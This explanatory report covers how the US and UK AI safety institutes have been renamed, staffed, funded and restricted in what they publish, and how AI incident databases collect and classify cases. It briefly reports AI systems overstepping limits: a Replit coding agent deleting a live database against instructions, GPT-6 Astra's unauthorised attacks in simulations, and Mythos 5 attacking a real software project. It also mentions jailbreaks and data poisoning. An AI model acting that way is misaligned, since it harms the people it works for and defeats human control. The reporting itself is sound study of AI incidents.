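In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee advanced AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). It would oversee standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents. Such a body would need many members, because developers could avoid containment rules by moving their tests to a country outside it.

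The two approaches can coexist if governments divide the work. Small groups can test unreleased models and handle weapons research, while a wider network develops methods and tests public models in many languages. China's absence is harder to justify in the wider network, because testing Chinese open models on public questions would not require sharing secrets.

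## Keeping an institute's mandate and independence

A government can weaken its institute without closing it. It can underfund the institute, replace its director or stop it from publishing, and testing may still continue much as before. Outsiders can check for signs of most of these changes.

| Weakness | What can go wrong | Sign an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| No founding statute | Ministers can rename, move or close the institute by announcement | Whether a law names the institute and lists its duties |
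| Small budget | Staff test fewer models, and less thoroughly | The yearly budget, leaving out one-off money |
| Political control of appointments | Directors learn which findings are unwelcome | How long directors stay, and how long the post is empty |
| Political control of publication | The public hears only convenient results | Which kinds of report stop appearing |
| Dependence on developers for access | Testers soften their findings to keep getting models | Whether reports name companies and include findings that embarrass them |
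| Staff moving to and from developers | Testers go easy on a past or future employer | Senior staff's previous and next jobs, and whether they gave up their shares |

None of these signs proves that anyone has altered a finding, since directors also leave for ordinary reasons and tight budgets are common. They are stronger evidence when several appear together, as they have at the US centre since 2025.

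### Two new names for the US centre

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

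Lutnick also made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the original institute was supposed to work with academics and civil society as well. But she traces this narrowing to the Biden administration. At its first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, NIST planned a working group on society and technology, which it later turned into one on safety and security. The centre still takes outside comments. For example, NIST says anyone can comment until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

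A change in the centre's priorities may matter more than its name. In a presentation by NIST (2026), the centre's chief of staff listed five focus areas. The first was supporting AI adoption throughout the American economy, which had not been on Lutnick's list of tasks. An agency that is meant to encourage adoption has a reason to hesitate before publishing something that would put buyers off. Britain separated promoting adoption from safety work when it founded its institute. One slide is weak evidence, though, of how the American centre's staff spend their time.

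The second renaming, which followed Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence" in autumn 2026, seems to have changed nothing but the name. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order kept the existing legal definition of AI but gave officials 60 days to develop a possible new one. The centre's page at NIST lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

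### The directors who left

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but held it for only four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Accounts of why Burns left differ. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, Mitchell (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said the department had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell's sources said this happened while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House wanted him out once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter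 dispute with the company at the time. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

The Post's explanation seems more likely, because the department gave no reason for changing its mind. If it is right, the White House was not applying a general rule against hiring from industry. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and kept his job. The Post's explanation would also mean that future directors could lose their job over a past employer's quarrel with the president.

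Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST at the end of June, was running the centre as well.

### What the centre still publishes

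According to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story, several officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order on AI security. The sources also said White House officials had made the centre take down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

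The instruction worried some in the president's party. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd supported a bigger role for the National Security Agency but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that its reports help American researchers and discourage businesses from using insecure Chinese models.

By November, news reports were saying, too broadly, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, and another of Kimi K3, also Chinese, soon afterwards. It carried out the second with the UK institute, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October it published its guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

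In early December, NIST's list of AI news included no assessments of American models published since the June instruction. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the GLM-5.2 assessment, and the centre had published few reports on American models before June. But the pattern is what one would expect if officials were allowing reports on foreign competitors and holding back the rest.

The reports that do appear are not simply propaganda. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two findings that an official who only wanted to show that America was far ahead would have left out. It put the model's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only about four months earlier, and it found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other open Chinese models.

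### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

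The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) added in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former government officials. Informal arrangements are particularly hard to check because there may be no published order setting out who can give instructions or about what.

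Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's judgements, or tone down its findings to please technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worries about secrecy and thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change while the centre's reports on American models stay private.

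Others reply that being close to the president could bring the centre more standing and perhaps more money. The claim about standing has some support. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government cut off foreign access to them in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. But Transformer found that the decision came out of a struggle between people the president listened to, and that the centre's tests had little influence on it.

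The UK institute is also close to its head of government and still publishes findings that embarrass American companies, so closeness to power doesn't have to stop an institute from publishing. The American arrangement is more worrying because the White House got closer to the centre after restricting what the centre could publish. I think the centre should accept the new reporting line only if it gets a written right to publish in return.

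### Money, and the bills in Congress

The Associated Press puts the US centre's regular budget of $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan to the centre from a government technology fund, spread over two years, and so puts British spending at almost six times the centre's. The regular budget is the better guide to what the centre can plan on, since the loan will run out and it is hard to offer permanent jobs with temporary money.

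The White House can ask for a bigger budget, but Congress has to approve it. The House science committee's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law. It would authorise only $20 million a year, because the House Appropriations Committee had set that ceiling for such bills.

In July the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and no law establishing the centre had passed. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

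A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft also limited state AI laws more than most Democrats would accept, which, according to Transformer, left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Its sponsors have been trying to pass parts of it separately.

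The committee's bill also calls for a study of moving the centre. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with secret weapons research, but a move there would probably make it even harder for the centre to publish.

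A statute would make the centre harder to close or to strip of its duties, and might help it recruit. It would not by itself have kept Burns in the job or prevented the June instruction on reports. To guard against both, Congress would also have to write rules on dismissing the director and publishing results, and give the centre enough money to act independently.

### Britain's change from safety to security

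When the UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, bias and freedom of speech were removed from its remit, while hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control stayed. Its research still covers more than its name suggests. Since the change, it has published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI models persuade people, and how much they speed up common tasks at work. It has also studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear.

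In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became the institute's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as a sign that national security would remain the focus. Beaumont replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had been promoted to a senior AI post in the institute's parent department. By September 2026 the institute had another director, Henry de Zoete. Despite this turnover, nothing suggests that ministers removed anyone over a past employer.

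There is a good case for the focus on security, since universities and charities are least able to test whether models help with weapons. It also makes sense for an institute with a small staff to put the most severe harms first. The focus has political advantages too. A Labour government and the Trump administration both dropped the word "safety" but kept testing models for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

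One objection is that security work tends towards secrecy. There is some support for this in the United States, where the national cyber director was among those who told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. British experience so far doesn't support it, since the institute has published a great deal since 2025, including an account of its own failed test in July 2026.

The stronger objection is that the institute no longer looks for bias in models. Someone who loses a job or a loan because a model is biased suffers a real harm, and the model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent does not prevent it. The government could meet this objection by giving another public body the job of testing for bias, with similar access to models. Adding bias back to the institute's list would help less if its staff had no time for it.

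### Are the institutes too close to developers?

Both institutes depend on the companies they test to give them unreleased models and technical information. The UK institute also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice AI company ElevenLabs, and it has studied the poisoning of training data with Anthropic. A tester that expects to write future papers with a company may be reluctant to embarrass it.

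Companies have also lobbied for the American centre. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed preserving its power with administration officials. OpenAI may find the centre undemanding, but it may equally respect the centre's technical work, or prefer dealing with civilian scientists to dealing with security officials who might delay a release. The lobbying is weak evidence of capture, though it shows that the centre isn't much of a threat to OpenAI's business.

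An institute's publications are a better test of its independence. The UK institute has published much that developers would rather not see, including its jailbreaks of leading models and its finding on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. In October 2026 it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working with the institute afterwards.

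Transformer found that the papers OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable described several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered, but none that the American centre had. The reason may be the centre's smaller staff or its secrecy rather than reluctance to criticise.

This is decent evidence that the UK institute is willing to embarrass its partners. It is less reassuring about what the institute leaves out, since its main trends report withheld the names of models and companies. Whether the US centre would also embarrass its partners is an open question, because its recent public assessments are of Chinese models, whose developers do not supply it with unreleased models.

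The movement of staff between institutes and AI companies is harder to judge. The UK institute recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, and many of the people Kratsios wants the American centre to hire for "tours of duty" would presumably return to AI companies afterwards. A ban on such hiring would leave both institutes without many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Giving up shares, as Burns did, removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester may still hope to go back to the same company in two years. An institute could deal with that by barring staff from evaluating a recent employer and publishing the rule, so that outsiders could check it against staff members' careers.

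This pressure is stronger on private evaluators. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that their companies can limit what such a firm sees or stop using it. A developer can refuse to give a government institute access to a model, but it can't take away the institute's budget.

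## Building a public record of AI incidents

### From private lists to a shared database

Before 2020, most public information about past AI failures was in lists that a few people kept on their own initiative. Catherine Olsson, formerly of the research lab Google Brain, Patrick Hall, of the law firm BNH.ai, and Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, kept such lists on Google Docs and GitHub, a site for sharing code. McGregor admired the lists but found them hard to use, because someone planning a particular product had to page through links to look for a similar case. Each list also reflected one person's view of what had gone wrong.

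McGregor, a machine learning engineer, began work on a replacement in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI. The people who kept the lists gave him their material, and he thanked them in *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that introduced the AI Incident Database in November 2020. The database opened with 1,174 articles on 77 incidents, according to The Batch's *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*.

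By 2022 the database had moved to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor and others founded to look after it. In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, took over development of the software. The Collaborative kept control of the data, as the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) explains.

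Pownall's list grew into a separate database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it started in June 2019 as a private project on risks to companies' reputations and later opened to the public. The OECD began its own AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023 and automated most of the work.

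### Who the AI Incident Database was for

McGregor intended the database for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. A product manager designing a video recommender for children could find record 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and add moderation requirements. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find the man arrested over a mistranslated "good morning". The officer would learn that nobody could rule out such errors, but that labelling text as machine-translated reduces the risk.

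Engineers could turn past failures into safety tests. Researchers could look for patterns across a whole field, such as policing, for which a 2020 search found 14 incidents.

The first three users need only one relevant case, so an incomplete collection can still serve them well. A researcher who wants to know whether police incidents are becoming more common needs a representative collection, which the database has never been.

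### From news article to finished record

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy case. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses this case in several examples, so readers can follow one event through the whole process.

A record starts with a link to a source, which anyone can submit. Most people send news articles, but some send court filings, academic papers or social media posts. The submitter or an editor enters the source's title, author, publication date and full text. Editors remove advertisements and menus but must not reword the text, because it is the evidence for the record. For the main source, they prefer a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing. If none is suitable, they look for a good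 news report without a paywall.

An editor then decides whether the event belongs in the database by asking five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help cause the harm?
- Was there real harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to it?
- Is the evidence good enough?

To answer the third question, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The bankruptcy motion qualifies because it reached a court, where other people had to deal with the errors. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, the editor would normally have treated them as a product error or an "issue", the database's word for a harm that has not yet occurred or been discovered.

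Next, the editor checks whether the database already has the event by searching for the firm, the case name, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases. If it does, the editor adds the new article to the existing record; otherwise, the event gets a new number. An editor who can't tell is supposed to keep the article and ask for a review. This search gets harder as the collection grows, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest matching records for each new report.

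The record's date is the day the harmful event happened, which here is the day the firm filed the motion. A court document that states the filing date is better evidence than the date of a news story. For a harm that continues over time, editors use the date of the earliest documented harm. If they can't establish either date, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of their main source.

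The editor also records which AI system was involved, who built it, who used it and whom it harmed. The editor lists Sullivan & Cromwell as the user, or "deployer", and adds the general label "law firms" so that people can find similar cases. The harmed parties can include the court and the participants in the case. If the firm hasn't disclosed which AI tool it used, editors are not allowed to infer the developer from its clients or from which tools are popular.

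Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters that a reader with no knowledge of the case could follow. If a claim comes from a pending lawsuit, the editor writes "allegedly" or a similar word, and keeps it if the company settles without admitting anything. Editors can state a violation as fact once a court or regulator has formally found one.

Editors add any later sanction, apology or corrected filing to the incident's existing record. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may have to rewrite or remove the record. They do not investigate events themselves, so a record can only be as reliable as its sources.

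### Many reports, one number

McGregor grouped reports of the same incident under one number for several reasons. People often disagree about what happened, as they did about how far to blame the technology or the people in the Boeing 737 MAX case, and readers can compare the accounts if they are in one place. Journalists also use different words for the same thing, so a record with many reports is easier to find. He thought the number of reports could also indicate public interest, but cautioned that heavily reported incidents may be more sensational rather than more damaging.

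He left the analysis to outside groups and their taxonomies, partly for political reasons. The companies and civil society groups that govern the Partnership often disagree. In 2018 one of its working groups briefly considered endorsing a Google dataset and competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, but the members couldn't agree because some doubted that anyone should improve the technology for use on people at all. Such an organisation was unlikely to agree on who was to blame for an incident such as a plane crash.

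The first records had no titles because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on them. The records held basic facts, such as dates and sources, to which competing groups could add classifications.

Editors have since taken on some of this judgement. They now write the titles and descriptions and name the alleged developer and deployer. Since May 2025, the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) has governed which new taxonomies the Collaborative accepts. Some of this was probably unavoidable, because hardly anyone could navigate more than a thousand untitled records. But what editors put in a title shapes how readers see an event, even if the title includes the word "allegedly".

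### Three definitions and two methods

The three databases use different definitions of what they collect. Sidhu and colleagues give AIAAIC's 2025 definition of an incident, which covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. The table compares this definition with the other two.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Sudden public event that causes or could cause harm | Event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed harm |
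| Harm that has not happened | Near harm is an incident, other risks are "issues" | Can be an incident | Hazard, with its own label |
| Technology | AI, including some fixed algorithms | AI, algorithms and automation | Systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs |
| Who decides | Human editors | Human editors | Language models |
| Main source | News articles that people submit | News and trade articles, with public submissions | News articles that software collects |

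AIAAIC also collects controversies. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, it asks particularly for cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. A public outcry over a secret algorithm could therefore get an entry in AIAAIC before anyone had documented harm to a particular person. The AI Incident Database would probably classify the same outcry as an "issue" rather than an "incident".

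The two human-edited databases haven't always recorded the same details either. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More* (2023) found that the AI Incident Database had fields for an incident's start and end dates and for the system's developer, while AIAAIC recorded the year and the operator. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) found that none of the three databases requires details of how an agent came to cause harm, a gap that may matter more than these differences as AI agents spread.

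The OECD uses a very different method. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor worked in September 2025. The news platform Event Registry processed more than 150,000 articles a day and grouped those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day involved AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discarded groups that seemed irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorted the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

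GPT-4o then classifies each article, and the system gives the event the most common label. If the model first classifies an event as an incident but labels two of its three articles as hazards, the system records the event as a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm. To avoid duplicates, the system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and uses a model to check whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD describes no human check of individual entries and says it does not independently verify the news reports.

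This is fast and cheap, but the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and news coverage usually continues for longer. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit a year after an injury could easily produce a second entry.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

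The human-edited AI Incident Database returned only 12 matches for the same year, but six were individual cases. Three others were safety tests, which Atherton and McGregor's guide now normally excludes if the failure stays inside the test, and the remaining three were general stories. The comparison shows that a bigger database may not contain more real events, but it doesn't prove that human editors find more, because the two searches used different filters.

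### Four hard cases

It is hard to say whether the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were AI incidents, because the flight control system that contributed to them followed fixed rules. The AI Incident Database included them as record 3 because its founders counted deterministic algorithms. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* page explains that its editors work from a growing set of rules, since experts have never agreed on what AI is. AIAAIC covers automation, so the crashes fit its scope whether or not the system counts as AI.

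The OECD's answer is less clear. Its definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and it is debatable whether a fixed program reading a sensor does that. In practice, the result might depend on whether journalists mentioned AI, because the monitor draws only on events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related term.

Record 3 also covers both crashes, though an editor starting today might well separate them. Under the current guide, a second crash with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm is a distinct event, which editors would normally record as a "variant" of the first.

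The arrest over the mistranslated post would probably count in all three databases. The police made the arrest, but the AI Incident Database doesn't require AI to be the only cause, and the OECD includes harm that AI causes indirectly. The mistranslation is an incident because it led to an arrest. Translation software makes mistakes constantly, and an error that nobody acts on is at most an issue. If an officer who could read the original post had stepped in before the arrest, the event would have been near harm in the AI Incident Database and probably a hazard for the OECD.

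The databases differ most clearly in how they treat near misses. Record 8 in the AI Incident Database describes Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD would call this a hazard if no one was hurt. AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm, but its definition also requires a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A car running a red light at an empty junction may involve none of these.

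The AI Incident Database also accepts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a factory robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that counts as near harm, but it usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked as designed. Without this rule, every successful emergency stop could become a record. But the database may miss cases where several safeguards failed and only the last one worked, which safety engineers would want to know about.

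Fraud with deepfakes (fake recordings or images of real people) can be hard to count because the same scam may be repeated many times. Suppose a gang uses cloned voices to phone 5,000 people and ask for money. The AI Incident Database can treat the incident as starting when the gang first uses a cloned voice on someone, even if nobody pays. If the sources describe a single operation with the same people, tools and aim, the editors can create one record for all 5,000 calls. They may add a separate record for a victim whose case is well documented and useful to find on its own.

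If 5,000 unconnected criminals each made one call, the same amount of fraud could in principle produce thousands of records. In practice, the editors would never hear about most of the calls. Those they did hear about would often not qualify as variants, because a variant must involve the same AI system and victims seldom know which system the caller used. A survey showing that thousands of people had lost money, without describing particular cases, would count as an "issue".

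In the OECD monitor, the number of entries would depend on press coverage. A fraud that newspapers followed for months might produce several entries, while thousands of unreported frauds would produce none. AIAAIC also requires an event to become public, but its definition doesn't specify whether repeated frauds count as one entry or many. A bank therefore can't use any of these databases to find out how common deepfake fraud is.

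### What the editors learned

Better rules have helped with some of these problems, but not all. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

Editors who rely on public sources often don't know which model was involved, how its owner had set it up or how many people it affected. The company may not know either if its logs are incomplete or deleted, or if customers have changed the system. Often, no one can establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Compulsory reporting would give editors more information but wouldn't remove these gaps. Paeth and colleagues propose marking which details are known and which are only possible, as one of the database's taxonomies already does.

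Even an incident's date can be uncertain. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials began using the algorithm. The harm also has no obvious end, because many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial trouble. An editor could treat the scandal as one incident or give each family its own. A single record would show the scale of the harm, while separate records would make it easier to study how it differed between families.

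Repeated reports led the database's editors to change its structure. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about the technology, but the editors were holding them back until someone documented a case in which it had misidentified a Palestinian. The system's existence arguably already violated people's rights, but it wasn't clear that AI was the cause, because human guards might have imposed similar harms without it. A new category called "issues" let the editors keep such reports without deciding whether AI had caused the harm.

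If every misidentification came to light, the editors would not have time to create a full record for each. Variants let them attach repeated events to the first incident with less work. McGregor and colleagues proposed identifiers made up of a database's name, an incident number and a variant number, so that national databases could use the same scheme without their identifiers clashing.

The variant system suits one machine that keeps making the same mistake, but it works less well for general-purpose chatbots because two users may suffer similar harm for different reasons. Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the records of such cases as related incidents, which doesn't imply that they had the same cause.

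Harm spread thinly over many people is probably the hardest to document. Record 348 concerns YouTube, whose recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to show that the videos harmed any one viewer, but the effect on public life could still be serious. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that such cases were among the most pressing to identify, and the editors chose to include them.

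The 2026 guide appears stricter. Under it, editors should record an issue rather than an incident if a source reports only a statistical disparity, without identifiable events. This makes incidents easier to compare, but it may leave harms to society out of the incident list when the only evidence for them is statistical. The loss would be smaller if researchers searched the issues as carefully as the incidents.

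### Size, staff and money

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Much of that difference could come from duplicates and general stories, so the OECD may not have found six times as many events. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) described AIAAIC as holding hundreds of incidents.

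The AI Incident Database numbers its records, but the highest number exceeds its count of incidents because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. The title of McGregor's May 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, suggests that the database held about that many reports by then.

Very few people do this work. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database listed two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, who is also the executive director. Four engineers at the Digital Safety Research Institute worked on the software. The board had three voting members, including Patrick Hall, whose list had helped start the collection.

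Atherton had contributed 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports. Mengesha and colleagues put total submissions at 5,866 in the spring, so he had supplied more than half. The collection therefore depends heavily on what one person has time to find and read, though his detailed guide should at least make it easier for someone else to take over.

The Collaborative relies on sponsors, grants and donations. Its page about the database has a link to its tax filing and an appeal for donations. In 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported the same weakness across the field, where databases depended on volunteers and inconsistent donations.

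The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the OECD monitor, and automation removes the need for most daily editing. In September 2025 the OECD was developing a form for people to submit incidents, and it planned to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These additions would bring in some of the harms that newspapers never cover.

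## Classifying incidents and reading the counts

More than a thousand incident records have to be sorted before people can learn from them. The AI Incident Database offers several taxonomies, none of them official. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) and the MIT causal taxonomy classify incidents by cause, while the CSET harm framework and the MIT domain taxonomy classify them by the harm they did.

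### One incident under four taxonomies

GMF is the most technical of the four. Annotators record what the AI system was for, what technology it used and what fault made it misbehave, such as too little training data. News reports often leave out the fault, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". They can also cite the text that supports the label, as Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

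The MIT causal taxonomy requires less technical knowledge. Annotators decide whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release.

Under CSET's framework, an event counts as AI harm only if there is a harmed party, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Annotators then separate tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm. The MIT domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven domains, such as discrimination or malicious use, and 24 subdomains.

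*The Agent Incident Registry* describes a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database even though people had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The table shows one reasonable way to classify the case.

| Taxonomy | Question | The Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | What technical fault caused it? | Goal: writing and running code (known). Technology: language model (known). Fault: failure to follow instructions (potential) |
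| MIT causal | Who caused it, on purpose or not, and when? | AI system, unintentional, after release |
| CSET harm | Who suffered what? | The database's owner suffered a tangible loss that has already occurred |
| MIT domain | What kind of risk was it? | AI system safety, failures and limitations: lack of capability or robustness |

The GMF fault is the least supported entry, since outsiders don't know why the agent ignored its instructions. "Unintentional" is also debatable because, although nobody wanted to lose the data, the agent chose and ran the commands itself.

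### How well people and machines agree

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, CSET had two people classify each incident independently, had colleagues review the results, and checked a random selection before publication. In July 2021, McGregor announced in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that CSET had classified every incident then in the database. But the process is slow, and the database has since grown much faster than people have classified its incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the taxonomy fields are optional and that editors fill them in inconsistently.

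Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of technologies made before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most new incidents under "other". Adding new categories would fix this but make it harder to compare recent years with earlier ones.

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to classify all the database's incidents under both MIT taxonomies, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The tracker also rates the severity of different kinds of harm on a scale based on CSET's framework. Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no taxonomy had been applied to the whole database, but this is true only of classification by people.

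The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how the tracker's team tested this method in a small pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The team compared the classifications of eight language models with those labels.

The two reviewers often disagreed. The team measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for an incident's risk level under the EU AI Act. A chart of "severe" AI incidents by year therefore depends heavily on which person or model rated them.

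Several models matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, MIT domain and MIT causes, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications the team tested.

This result probably overstates the model's performance. The team developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, and a single incident can change some of the scores by ten percentage points. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the human reviewers. Each reviewer's score depended on matching another person's first attempt, while the models' scores depended on matching labels that two people had discussed and corrected. The team plans a larger study that holds back some incidents for testing.

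### The latest counts

| Source | Method | Latest total | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports, editors write records | Record numbers up to 1697 in September 2026 | 233 incidents in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Software collects news, language models sort it | About 19,533 incidents and hazards on 1 December 2026 | About 1,900 more than in mid-September |
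| MIT tracker | A language model classifies the AI Incident Database's records | 1,600 incidents | Fraud a growing share every year from 2021 to 2025 |

The AI Incident Database's yearly figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, as Help Net Security reported in April 2026. An earlier analysis found only 346 incidents for 2025, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. The AI Index count is probably higher because editors add older events to the database. In September 2026, for example, they added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022. Totals for recent years are therefore likely to keep rising.

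The number of new records also depends on what editors choose to look for. The database added 101 record numbers from August to October 2025, 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and 148 from May to July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against using the groups of similar cases in that last batch to measure how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the new records concern Kosovo, because he noticed reports of faked videos around an election there and searched back through the local press.

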